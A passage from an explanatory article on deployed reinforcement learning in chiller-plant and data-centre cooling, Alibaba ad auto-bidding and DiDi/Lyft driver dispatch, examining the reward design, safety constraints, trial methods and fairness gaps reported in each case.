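3. It removes any combination that might break a limit on the sensors. For an upper limit u, a combination survives only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread of the ten predictions and α is a caution weight.
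4. It scores the combinations that are left, picks one and sends it to the building.

The caution weight was 1 in these trials. If the water must stay below 45°F (about 7°C), a forecast of 44 with a spread of 0.5 passes because the sum is 44.5. A forecast of 44.2 with a spread of 1 fails because the sum is 45.2, even though the forecast alone is below the limit.

Lower scores are better, and the scoring uses the spread in two opposite ways. Suppose only two combinations remain, A and B. The networks predict that A will use 100 kilowatts with a spread of 10, and that B will use 104 kilowatts with a spread of 2.

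| Option | Predicted power | Spread | Cautious score, μ + σ | Exploring score, μ − σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 110 | 90 |
| B | 104 | 2 | 106 | 102 |

On 95 per cent of decisions the software exploits its current estimates by choosing the option with the best cautious score, which is B. It would pick A only if the caution weight were below 0.5. On the other 5 per cent it explores by choosing at random, with higher probabilities for better exploring scores, so A is more likely to be chosen than B. If A does use about 100 kilowatts when the software tries it, A's spread should shrink. At a spread of 3, A's cautious score would be 103, and the software would start to choose it routinely.

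LinUCB at Yahoo always added a bonus for uncertainty, whereas this algorithm usually subtracts a penalty for it. This makes sense because a bad cooling setting can warm a whole building, which is a more serious mistake than showing one reader a bad headline.

The system retrains its networks daily on data up to the most recent day. This is a modest form of reinforcement learning, because it credits each choice only with results over the next 15 minutes, or three decisions. Like the version of SlateQ that YouTube tested, it improves on past behaviour by one step, and the next day's training starts from the improved behaviour.

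### Trials in two buildings

Luo and colleagues tested the software at a university chiller plant and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, the software and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's decisions wouldn't affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

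The software saved about 9 per cent of the plant's energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Alternating days is not quite random assignment, but it gives both controllers similar weather and, over a fortnight, the same days of the week. The trials are therefore better evidence than the historical comparison at Google's data centers, although the savings were smaller. Trane's rules were also hard to beat because engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. The software saved more in cooler weather and at lower loads, so a midsummer trial might have found smaller savings.

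In one trial, the savings grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks may have improved with more data, but they also mention software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for savings. The same explanations could account for part of the rise in savings from 12 to 30 per cent in Google's data centers.

The software saved some energy by often making the cooling towers work harder to produce colder water, which reduced the chillers' energy use by more than it increased the towers'. Google's operator had noticed a similar trick in winter. Trane's rules kept the water at a fixed target temperature, whereas the software adjusted it to the conditions.

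Trane kept a switch that allowed or blocked the software's control. The system automatically returned control to the old rules if the software broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Either company could disable the software at any time, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

### What went wrong

The most serious fault was that the early networks' predictions did not depend on the settings they were supposed to help choose. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly changed in its logs. A network could therefore get a good error score by predicting energy use from the weather and the load alone. Such a network predicts the same energy use for all 100,000 combinations of settings, so it is useless for choosing between them. The news site has the same problem if it always shows its favourite headline, and Lazic and colleagues encountered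 it in their week of old data.

Luo and colleagues detected the fault with tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a low cooling load but less at a high load. To test whether a model had learned this, they took a moment from the log, changed only the number of chillers, and checked whether the prediction moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. The combined results of many such tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

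To fix the fault, the team cut the inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50 and used different inputs for different predictions. They accepted that some of these changes made ordinary forecasts less accurate. Even then, the networks couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team eventually trained them only on data from days when the software was in control, although there was about ten times as much data from Trane's controller.

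Temperature sensors drifted over months, and their readings jumped after recalibration. Some sensors stuck at one value or reported physically implausible ones. Chillers also became less efficient as dirt and mineral scale built up, then recovered after cleaning. With only about 300 readings a day, the networks had little data for adapting to these changes.

The software learned to compensate for one miscalibrated sensor. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the master sensor, which measured whether the water met its 45°F limit. Setting the chiller to 45°F would therefore have produced 43°F on the master sensor, colder than necessary. The software set it to 47°F, which produced the permitted 45°F. This saved energy and broke no rule, but it relied on the master sensor being right. If the master sensor had been reading low, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm while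 the records showed full compliance.

The limits were also hard to write down. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. The team worked with Trane and the managers to define 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings. It could guarantee that the software met the constraints on settings, because the software never generated a forbidden one. Meeting the constraints on sensor readings depended on predictions, and the software occasionally violated them, about as often as the old controller did.

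Some constraints contradicted each other, so at times the software ruled out every candidate action, and control went back to the old rules while engineers looked for the conflict. Other constraints were stricter than intended. Several times, engineers noticed Trane's controller taking actions that the new software would have chosen if the constraints had allowed it, and they relaxed the limits. Every mistake in the list removed options, so these errors made the system too cautious, unlike the errors people usually worry about with badly specified goals.

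The system also could not handle decisions with very different time scales. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, but a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours. A 15-minute prediction doesn't show whether the building can run with one fewer chiller for the next two hours, so the engineers wrote rules to choose the number of chillers. The order in which the chillers start can change only every few weeks, since their running times have to balance over that period. The team left this decision out of the software's control.

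Nobody knows how much each of these repairs contributed, because the trials were too short to compare two versions side by side in enough different weather.

### Later systems

Meta restricted its system differently, training the cooling policy in a physics-based simulator because it considered learning on live equipment too risky. Since 2021 the policy has set the airflow in one pilot region, where Meta reports 20 per cent less fan energy and 4 per cent less water use. Phaidra (2026), which makes cooling software, says in a press release that its reinforcement-learning agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent in live clusters of AI hardware.

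In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a more detailed test at a commercial data center in China. They trained a policy entirely on logs from the existing controllers, without any exploration. Such logs contain little variety, as both Google teams had found, so the researchers built physical knowledge into the model. The model represents which sensors and cooling units are near each other, and its predictions must be consistent whether time runs forwards or backwards, as the underlying laws of physics are.

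The operator at first let the policy control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a server room. After those tests went well, the operator let it control 6 and then all 11. Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violations of the safety limits over more than 2,000 hours of experiments in two rooms. The policy mostly ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at 90 per cent speed uses about 73 per cent of its full power.

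The researchers chose comparison periods with similar server loads and did not assign them at random. When they compared neighbouring days in May, the savings were 14 to 18 per cent. The figures of 20 and 21 per cent come from comparing autumn runs, when the policy controlled every unit, with the same days in May under the old controllers. The metric also counts only the energy used by the air-cooling units relative to the servers. It excludes the central plant, which may have used more energy because the valves were open wider, so the saving for the whole cooling system could be smaller.

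The team compared its method with others on a small test installation with 22 servers. Two competing reinforcement-learning methods used little energy but let the air exceed its temperature limit, so they would have looked excellent if judged on energy use alone.

This case does not fully meet the three conditions set earlier for a useful example. The policy ran in production and had real effects, but it learned from another controller's logs rather than from the results of its own choices. The trials by Luo and colleagues meet all three.

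Evidence from working facilities is still scarce. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) reviewed 28 studies of methods for controlling cooling, scheduling computing work or moving it to places and times with cleaner electricity in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*. Eighteen studies used only simulation or replayed data, two used a physical testbed or field deployment, and three reported results from a production facility. The other five had no controller in operation. They conclude that deployment evidence for learned cooling control "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

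Infobae's *IA soluciona su propio gasto energético* (2026) reports that software from Penn State could cut cooling energy by more than 24 per cent, but the researchers tested it on a simulated data center in Houston. A simulation can leave out problems that occur in real plants, such as drifting sensors and contradictory limits, if its designers don't think to include them.

None of the 28 control studies accounted for water use or examined whether cheaper cooling leads companies to buy more computing, which could cancel part of the saving. These counts are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. The review also covered only published work, and Ullah and colleagues note that companies publish few of their industrial results.

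## Ad bidding at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it trained software to bid in ad auctions on its shopping platform, Taobao. The effect of a bid depends partly on what rival advertisers bid, and software may be choosing those bids too, whereas the effect of a setting in a cooling plant depends on the weather, the load and the machinery.

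When a shopper opens the Taobao app, the platform auctions the ad slots on the page within milliseconds, a practice known as real-time bidding. Each merchant sets a daily budget and a goal, such as clicks or purchases, and the platform's software bids on the merchant's behalf. Li and Tang (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that only the platform has the data and computing power to bid well. But even the platform can't foresee which slots will come up later in the day or what they will cost. The software can use up the budget by bidding too high in the morning and miss bargains in the evening, or bid too low and end the day with money unspent.

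### Why one number is enough

Suppose slot i is worth vᵢ to the merchant, measured for example in expected sales, and costs cᵢ. Let xᵢ be 1 if the merchant buys the slot and 0 otherwise. The merchant wants the largest possible Σ xᵢvᵢ while keeping Σ xᵢcᵢ within the budget B. The standard approach puts a price, λ (lambda), on each yuan of the budget and maximises

Σ xᵢ(vᵢ − λcᵢ) + λB

Each slot now has its own term, so the merchant should buy a slot whenever vᵢ − λcᵢ is positive, or equivalently, whenever it costs less than vᵢ/λ. This makes λ the least value that each yuan spent must bring in.

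In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The price a merchant faces is therefore the best competing bid, and a bid of

bᵢ = vᵢ/λ

wins exactly the slots that cost less than vᵢ/λ, without the merchant having to know any price in advance. If there is no budget limit and value is in money, the best bid is simply the value itself, as *Optimal Real-Time Bidding Frameworks Discussion* (2016) shows. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace* (2022) shows that they should bid somewhat less than v/λ.

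With perfect foresight, a single λ would be close to ideal for the whole day. Without that foresight, the software has to start from a guess, then raise λ when it spends too fast and lower it when it spends too slowly.

For example, a merchant might have 1,000 yuan to spend in a day and a λ of 2, so each yuan must bring in at least 2 yuan of expected sales. A slot with expected sales of 0.60 yuan gets a bid of 0.30. By noon the merchant has spent 600 yuan, and at that rate the money will run out at 8 p.m. A simple pacing rule multiplies the starting λ by the fraction of the day remaining divided by the fraction of the budget remaining, here 0.5/0.4. That raises λ to 2.5, which saves money by first giving up the slots with the lowest expected sales per yuan. The bid on a similar slot falls to 0.24. If the best competing bid is 0.20, the merchant still wins and still pays 0.20. If it is 0.28,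 the merchant now loses the slot, which would have brought in only 2.14 yuan of expected sales per yuan spent.

The pacing rule spreads spending evenly over the day, which is a mistake when most of the good ad slots come up in the evening. Alibaba's researchers wanted software that could learn such patterns.

### Learning when to spend

In *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a Q-learning agent to adjust λ every 15 minutes. The agent's inputs are the time, its remaining budget, its rate of spending, the cost of its recent slots, the share of auctions it is winning and the value it has just bought. It can leave λ unchanged or raise or lower it by 1, 3 or 8 per cent. In the example above, the agent would need three 8 per cent increases to bring λ to 2.5.

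*Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Cai, Ren and Zhang, 2017) used a learner that chose a separate bid for every slot. An advertiser on a large platform may face billions of slots a day, and Wu and colleagues considered that this method needed too much computation at that scale. Adjusting λ instead requires only 96 decisions a day and keeps the bids in the form that is best in theory.

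The obvious reward is the value of the slots won in the past 15 minutes. An agent trained on it learned to keep lowering λ, because higher bids always win more slots right away, and it ran out of money early in the day. It obtained only 41.8 per cent of the value that the best λ, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. The discount factor was 1, so evening slots counted in full. But early in training the agent got large immediate rewards for bidding high, so it kept bidding high and rarely had money left by the evening. It therefore had few chances to learn the value of saving money in the morning.

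Wu and colleagues instead credited each choice with the best full-day total the agent had achieved after making that choice in that situation. This raised the score to 89.3 per cent. They prove that the new reward leaves the best policy unchanged if every day starts the same way and the same choices always have the same results. Real auctions involve chance, so the best recorded total may be partly due to luck.

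The main test used logs of 2 billion ad slots from ten days in January 2018, with seven days for training and three for testing. Across 500 campaigns, the agent averaged 92.4 per cent of the hindsight optimum, against 52.6 per cent for a fixed λ, 80.7 per cent for the pacing rule and 79.1 per cent for the 2017 method. It gained most when the starting λ was badly wrong, but the 2017 method did slightly better when the starting λ was less than 20 per cent too low. On a second dataset, the agent won 4.3 per cent more real clicks than the 2017 method. Wu and colleagues say their system was already running in industrial advertising, but they give no live results.

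Auction logs contain more information than Yahoo's news logs did, because they include the cost of slots the merchant lost. A simulator can therefore calculate whether a different bid would have won, but only by assuming that the other bids would have stayed the same.

### Many learners in the same auction

Jin, Song and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* by training several bidding agents together. Taobao had too many merchants to give each one an agent, so the team sorted them into three groups by sales. Each group's agent could raise or lower its merchants' hand-set bids by up to 90 per cent. In one version, each agent's reward was its own group's sales, while in the other, all three agents shared a reward equal to the total sales of all merchants.

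| Merchants' sales, in yuan | Bids set by hand | Each agent rewarded for its own group | All agents rewarded for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 231 | 1,590 | 1,185 |
| Group 2 | 817 | 4,763 | 698 |
| Group 3 | 4,299 | 11,845 | 17,617 |
| Total | 5,347 | 18,199 | 19,501 |

The shared reward raised total sales by 7 per cent, though results varied enough between runs that this gain is uncertain. Sales by group 3, which already sold the most, rose 49 per cent, while sales by group 2 fell 85 per cent. Group 2's merchants even sold less than they had with hand-set bids, although they still spent nearly all of their budgets. The shared reward did nothing to protect them, because it counted a sale by group 3 just as much as one by group 2. Requiring a minimum level of sales for each group would have prevented this.

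Group 2's sales also depended on whether agents bid for the other groups. When agents with the shared reward bid for groups 1 and 2 while group 3 kept its hand-set bids, group 2's sales were 7,088 yuan. They fell to 698 yuan when group 3 had an agent too.

Jin and colleagues argue that higher total sales benefit shoppers, who find what they want, and, in the long run, the platform. But the merchants pay for the ads, and those in group 2 would presumably prefer software that served their own interests.

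Competition caused a different problem when the team added agents. Total sales were highest with three or four agents and fell as the number rose to 30. The agents bid aggressively early on, and many spent their budgets and dropped out, although they could have done better by waiting for cheaper auctions.

These results came from a simulator that used one in twenty visits from the first three hours of two days. It estimated sales from predicted clicks and purchases. The team was still preparing a live test when it published the paper, so the apparent tripling of sales over hand-set bids had not been confirmed in real sales.

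Cooperation among bidders can also hurt the platform. In a second-price auction, if every bidder halves its bid, the same bidder wins and pays half as much. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (2021) reports that earlier cooperative methods did not prevent all the advertisers from bidding extremely low. It adds a constraint on the platform's revenue and reports better results in A/B tests on Taobao. *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (2021) instead trains additional agents to set minimum bids that push the bidding agents' bids back up.

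Bidders may end up bidding low even without a shared reward. In simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), separate learners settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. This resembles the tacit collusion economists worry about among pricing algorithms. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cautions that such studies use simple learners such as Q-learning, while the main systems on large platforms solve a different problem, spreading a budget over many auctions.

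### When the simulator picks the wrong policy

Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, checked how well Alibaba's simulator predicted live results. They scored ten policies in the simulator by the share of the hindsight optimum each achieved, the measure Wu and colleagues had used, and then ran A/B tests on Taobao. The policy that ranked first in the simulator came ninth in the live tests, the third came last, and the seventh came first. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.5. With only ten policies this could be chance, but it gives no reason to trust the simulator. At Yahoo, by contrast, replay had ranked live policies reliably.

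The team identifies two main causes. First, the simulator includes only the final auctions that the advertiser reached. Before each final auction, Taobao uses a rough estimate of value to narrow about a million advertisers to roughly a hundred, so a policy that bids higher would reach extra auctions that the simulator leaves out. Second, the simulator keeps prices fixed, although real prices change as other advertisers adjust their bids.

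Mou and colleagues therefore trained their policies on data from real auctions, which meant experimenting with merchants' money. They warn that software that bids too high for long can use up the budget on expensive purchases, while software that bids too low can leave most of it unspent. The team limited the expected loss over the whole day. A list of forbidden bids, like the limits on cooling settings, would not have addressed the problem, because a single bid that is too high or too low does little harm.

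Their software sets a multiplier a, equal to 1/λ, so that each bid is a × v. The exploring policy starts from the multiplier a₀ that the existing policy would choose. For a limited number of consecutive steps, n, it may pick any multiplier between a₀ − ξ and a₀ + ξ. For the rest of the day it follows the existing policy. Let L be the most that changing the multiplier by 1 at a single step could cost over the rest of the day. Ignoring discounting, the expected loss is at most L × ξ × n. To keep it below a limit ε, the team sets

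ξ = ε/(L × n)

If the existing policy gets 1,000 purchases a day, a 5 per cent limit allows a loss of 50. If L is 100 purchases and exploration lasts 10 steps, the multiplier can move by 0.05 in either direction. Exploring for twice as long would halve that range. The guarantee depends on L being accurate, and L is based on assumed limits on how many more slots a higher bid can win and how much the remaining budget is worth.

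Within the range, the exploration policy favours multipliers close to the existing one and those that the policy in training rates highly. In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, it reduced purchases by 1.83 per cent, while plain random variation reduced them by 3.32 per cent. Both losses were within the 5 per cent limit. Under the exploration policy, advertisers also spent 0.67 per cent more, so each purchase cost them about 2.5 per cent more.

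The team worked in rounds on Taobao in April and May 2022. It collected data from 10,000 advertisers, trained a new policy offline, tested it and used it to guide the next round of exploration. The training method is designed to give low value estimates to bids that the data don't cover. The first new policy got 3.20 per cent more purchases than Alibaba's best simulator-trained policy, and the last got 3.75 per cent more.

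The team trained the first of those policies on logs from the policy already running, before any exploration. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from replacing simulated auctions with records of real ones. In direct comparisons, each later policy beat its predecessor by 40 to 88 purchases out of roughly 8,000 to 9,000, but chance could easily produce differences of about 130. When the team retrained the first kind of policy from ten random starting points, nine versions beat the simulator-trained one, but the average gain was only about 1.3 per cent.

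Even these live gains may have come partly from other merchants' losses. Advertisers in the two halves of an A/B test can compete in the same auctions, so one half may gain by taking ad slots from the other. Li and Tang list this interference among the weaknesses of second-price auctions with automated bidders.

### Bidding agents in 2025 and 2026

Automated bidders increasingly dominate ad auctions, according to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026). The basic task has changed little. *PlatformBid* (2026) describes platforms that update a few numbers like λ at intervals such as 30 minutes.

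The training has changed more, and much recent research uses generative models, which learn to reproduce patterns in logged campaigns. One kind, the decision transformer, takes in a record of the day so far and a target for the value still to be won, then predicts the adjustment that usually followed in the logs. Engineers give it a high target when they use it. Another kind, the diffusion model, generates a plausible path for the whole day's spending and then produces adjustments that follow it. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) also cites several bidders built on language models. These are separate from the language models that write ads.

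A model that imitates logged bids doesn't learn what would happen if it bid in ways the logs don't contain. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) identifies this as a bottleneck for generative bidders. *Optimal Return-to-Go Guided Decision Transformer for Auto-Bidding in Advertisement* (2025) gets around it by adding high-scoring simulated days to the training data, which brings back the risk that the simulator is wrong. *TUGB* (2026), published four years after Mou and colleagues' live experiments, still calls direct exploration in live auctions financially risky. It proposes reinforcement learning with safeguards against simulated days where the model's uncertainty is high.

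### Harm to advertisers and platforms

The clearest examples of bidding agents learning harmful behaviour come from logs and simulations. Agents emptied their budgets early, sacrificed one group of merchants to raise the total, and bid low together at the platform's expense. Mou and colleagues report a loss on the live system, but it was a planned part of exploration.

Advertisers have suffered larger losses elsewhere, but the causes are unclear. Meta's automated systems overspent by tens of millions of dollars in a few hours in April 2023, by some estimates cited in AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*. Advertisers' cost caps also failed. Gizmodo reported that some campaigns spent their entire budgets within hours without getting more views or clicks, and quoted Meta as blaming "a technical issue".

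Small businesses later made similar complaints about Meta's Advantage+ shopping campaigns, according to a Verge report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. EMARKETER's *Meta faces backlash as automated ad system drains budgets with little payoff* reports that Meta said it had fixed the technical problems, but that advertisers kept complaining.

These episodes resemble the behaviour of Wu and colleagues' badly rewarded agent, which also spent its money too early, but a software bug or a bad sales forecast could have the same effect, and no public evidence shows that Meta's software had learned to do this. Smaller harms would be even harder to detect, because the platform runs the bidding software and holds the auction records. A merchant who lost 1.83 per cent of purchases, the average loss during Mou and colleagues' exploration, would probably never notice.

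## Matching drivers to riders at DiDi and Lyft

Matching a driver to a rider affects the rest of the day by moving the driver, much as an ad bid does by using up part of a budget. After a trip to the airport, for example, there may or may not be another passenger there for the driver to pick up. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, and Lyft, an American one, both trained software to take this into account.

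The simplest rule is to send the nearest free driver to each request as it arrives. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong within a minute. A first rider asks for a car when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two minutes away, so B gets the trip. A second rider then appears, five minutes from B but ten from A. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total, whereas the opposite pairing would have taken 8. DiDi and Lyft therefore collect requests for a few seconds and match them in a batch.

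DiDi originally offered each request to every driver within a set radius and gave it to the first who accepted. It then matched drivers to riders centrally to minimise pickup distances. The company didn't simply maximise fares because, when requests outnumber drivers, the most expensive trips would be served first, even with long pickups, and people who want short rides would be repeatedly passed over (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2020, *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*).

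### What a place is worth

Minimising pickup distance doesn't account for where each trip ends. DiDi's first reinforcement-learning system divided a city into hexagons and the day into blocks of a few minutes. For each pairing of hexagon and time block, s, it estimated V(s), the amount a typical driver there would earn by the end of the day. In one large Chinese city, the suburbs had high values before the morning rush because many people there wanted rides to the centre, while the centre had higher values before the evening rush.

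The software scores each possible match as

fare + γᵏ · V(s′) − V(s)

where s is the driver's current place and time, s′ is where and when the trip would end, γ is the discount factor and k is the time the whole job takes. The score is the amount the driver gains by taking the trip, including the effect on later earnings.

Suppose there is no discounting and the driver's current location has a value of 6. A trip with a fare of 10 that ends where the value is 5 scores 10 + 5 − 6 = 9. A trip with a fare of 8 that ends where the value is 9 scores 8 + 9 − 6 = 11, so it ranks higher despite the lower fare. With discounting, a long pickup lowers the score because it delays both the fare and everything the driver earns afterwards.

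The values let software that uses only the current batch of requests make choices that help hours later. As in Q-learning, repeated updates pass the value of later trips back to the places that led to them, so the software doesn't have to simulate those trips before it sends out a car.

### Assigning all the drivers together

Two drivers can't both take the best trip, so the software has to choose a set of matches. Suppose driver A scores 9 on the first trip and 11 on the second. Driver B, who is far from the first passenger, scores 4 on the first trip and 10 on the second. Giving A the second trip, where A scores higher, leaves B with the first, for a total of 15. Giving A the first trip and B the second makes the total 19. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the set with the highest total without checking every combination, and it is fast enough to run every few seconds.

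Subtracting the value of the driver's current spot matters when there are more drivers than requests. Suppose two drivers are equally close to the passenger with the fare of 8, but one is in a spot worth 6 and the other in a spot worth 3. Their scores are 11 and 14, so the driver in the poorer spot gets the trip, and the other stays where the prospects are better. If every driver gets a passenger, the subtraction makes no difference, because it lowers the total score of every possible matching by the same amount.

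### Why a test has to switch the whole city

An ordinary A/B test would give half the riders the new policy and half the old one, but both halves would share the same drivers. Suppose 120 people want a ride and 100 drivers are free. If the new policy gets cars for 55 of its 60 riders, only 45 cars are left for the other 60. The test shows a 22 per cent improvement, although the city still serves 100 people. The test can also understate a gain, because if the new policy moves drivers to better places, riders in both groups benefit.

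A switchback test avoids this by alternating between two policies, running one at a time across the whole city. DiDi switched every three hours and reversed the order each day, so over an even number of days each policy ran equally often at each time of day.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. The old policy starts each slot with drivers where the new policy left them, so its results include some of the new policy's benefit. After Lyft turned on its new policy, most measures took two or three hours to settle, so the team concluded that it needed slots of more than four hours. It also discarded data from around each switch. If DiDi's cities settled at a similar speed, its three-hour slots probably understated the gains.

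Switchbacks also can't detect slow changes in behaviour, because the same drivers and riders experience both policies. If the new policy gradually led some drivers to quit, they would be missing from the old policy's slots too.

### DiDi's first deployments

DiDi began this research in 2017, and Xu and colleagues described the first system in 2018. The system learned its table of values from a period of past trips, such as a month, and updated its policy at intervals of days to weeks. Qin and colleagues report that it went into production in more than 20 large Chinese cities after successful switchback tests against distance-based matching. They don't say how much it improved results there.

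The table had little data for hexagons that drivers rarely visited, so its values there were unreliable. Tang, Qin and colleagues replaced it with a neural network in *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching* (2021, first presented in 2019), so that data from one place also informed the estimates for nearby places. They also penalised sharp changes in the network's estimates between nearby places or times, because a false spike could distort many matches at once.

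In live tests in three Chinese cities, total driver income rose by 0.73, 0.93 and 1.65 per cent over the policy then in production. The share of requests that drivers answered rose by 0.60 to 1.39 per cent, and the share that ended in a completed trip rose by 0.49 to 1.20 per cent. DiDi's live system could run only a simplified version of the network, without information on current supply and demand. In simulations, the full version had raised income by an average of 3 to 8 per cent over distance-based matching.

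Qin and colleagues report that DiDi's neural network produced gains of 0.5 to 2 per cent in tests in several additional cities. *Increasing ride-share efficiency*, from INFORMS, the professional society that gave DiDi its 2019 Wagner Prize for this work, reports gains of up to 2 per cent alongside use in 20 cities, which wrongly suggests that the gains came from those 20. DiDi handled tens of millions of requests a day, so even a 1 per cent gain could mean hundreds of thousands more trips.

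### Learning in real time

These DiDi systems learned in batches, like most of the systems described so far. Lyft started its project in early 2020, and the pandemic soon made old data a poor guide to where drivers and riders would be. Lyft's engineers built a system that updates its values in every matching cycle, which lasts a few seconds.

After each match, the system changes the value of the driver's starting point by

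V(s) ← V(s) + α[fare + γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s)]

where d is the length of the trip and α sets how fast the system learns. The part in brackets is the match score again. In the earlier example, the winning trip scored 11 from a spot worth 6. If α is 0.1, the spot's value rises to 7.1, and the next batch of matches uses the new figure. When a driver waits without a passenger, the fare is zero and the discount slightly lowers the value of the spot. Many idle drivers in one place therefore push its value down.

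Azagirre and colleagues illustrate this with Miami. On New Year's Eve, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the values climbed above those of the previous week, then returned to normal several days later, without anyone having to retrain a model for the holiday.

The system learns only these values in real time. People chose the matching formula, the discount factor and the rules about which drivers can take which trips. Lyft's team also decided against a neural network because it would not be transparent enough for such a critical part of the service. Instead, the system adds up separate values for features such as the area, the time and the type of car. An early version still made poor matches in a significant number of cases because it left out some complications of Lyft's market.

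In 2021 Lyft ran month-long switchback tests in all its cities, one set in large, dense regions and another in smaller, sparser ones. The share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13 per cent. Riders cancelled 3 per cent fewer requests, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1 per cent. Lyft estimated that the system would add more than $30 million a year in revenue and let drivers serve millions more riders. It launched the system in all its ride-hailing areas late that year.

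The revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models, and nearly all the authors worked there at some point. The fall in unfilled requests is more convincing, because the company measured it directly by switching the policy on and off. It also fits the system's purpose of having drivers where and when riders needed them.

Azagirre and colleagues call Lyft's system the first documented ride-hailing system to learn its matching policy in real time. DiDi's researchers make a similar claim in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that matches drivers every two seconds and updates its values every ten. DiDi made it the main method in one large city outside China in late December 2021. It matters little which company was first, because Lyft's launch covered far more places and Zhiwei Qin is an author of both papers.

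Before that launch, DiDi compared a limited version of its system with matching that ignored the future. The two alternated every three hours for two weeks in five cities, listed here from most requests to fewest.

| City | Driver income | Requests answered | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | +1.26% | +0.53% | +0.68% |
| I | +1.98% | +0.09% | +0.26% |
| IV | +0.28% | +0.46% | +0.45% |
| V | −0.74% | −0.87% | −0.82% |
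| VI | +0.15% | −0.30% | −1.10% |

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues summarise this as a 1.3 per cent rise in driver income, but that average weights each city by its number of requests, and Cities I and II account for 86 per cent of the weight. If all five cities counted equally, the rise would be about 0.6 per cent. They suggest that short-sighted matching already works well in small cities, where drivers and riders are sparse. That could explain why the new system gained little there, but not why it did worse.

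After the full launch, the team compared the city with cities that had not made the change and estimated a 5.35 per cent improvement in one unnamed major metric. This comparison is weaker evidence than the switchback tests because something else may have changed in that city at the same time.

### What the totals leave out

DiDi's systems maximise the total income of all drivers. That total can rise even when some drivers lose income, as happened with total sales in Alibaba's simulations. Suppose 100 drivers earn 200 yuan each in a day. If 80 of them gain 5 yuan and 20 lose 10, the total rises by 1 per cent, which is about the size of DiDi's gains. The match score would not reflect the losses, because its values describe a typical driver and don't include each driver's past earnings.

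Qin and colleagues argue that subtracting the value of a driver's current location promotes fairness, because it favours drivers in lower-value locations when there are too few requests for all the drivers. This probably helps drivers stuck in quiet areas. But the rule compares drivers' locations, not their earnings, so a driver who has earned nothing all day can still lose a trip for being parked near a busy station.

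Riders could also lose out because of where they are going. In the worked example, the passenger who would have paid 10 lost the driver to someone paying 8, because the cheaper trip left the driver in a better place to find later trips. When cars are scarce, people travelling to areas with little onward business may wait longer or get no car. The method can also improve service to a neglected place if drivers who go there find well-paid trips quickly and the place's value rises. But Lyft's updates use completed matches and idle drivers, so an unserved request adds nothing to the value of the place it came from, and the system has to rely on estimates from similar places and times.

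Matching drivers to the trips that earn them the most can make passengers wait longer, because those trips are not always the closest. Tang and colleagues found in simulations that DiDi could shorten pickup distances by giving them more weight in matching, but driver income then fell. Their live results don't include pickup distance, so they don't show whether passengers waited longer when drivers earned more.

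Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers had more opportunity to earn and riders waited less, but give no figures for either. They also don't show how the 13 per cent fall in unfilled requests varied across neighbourhoods. It could have come mostly from city centres that already had good service. DiDi's results for individual cities are the closest these papers come to a breakdown, and they show losses in some of the smaller markets.

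DiDi's more recent research still relies on broad measures. *GenMatch* (2026) tests a new matching method in five of the company's international cities and scores it on average pickup time, the total value of completed trips, and whether drivers accept and complete trips.

The companies could measure much of what is missing with data they already collect. The same people often drive under both policies in a switchback test, so analysts could compare each driver's hourly earnings under the two and check whether the lowest earners lost income. They could also compare waiting times in each neighbourhood, and treat both measures as guardrail metrics. Drivers and riders can't easily make these comparisons, because each sees only their own trips.

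## Trade execution and fuel pricing

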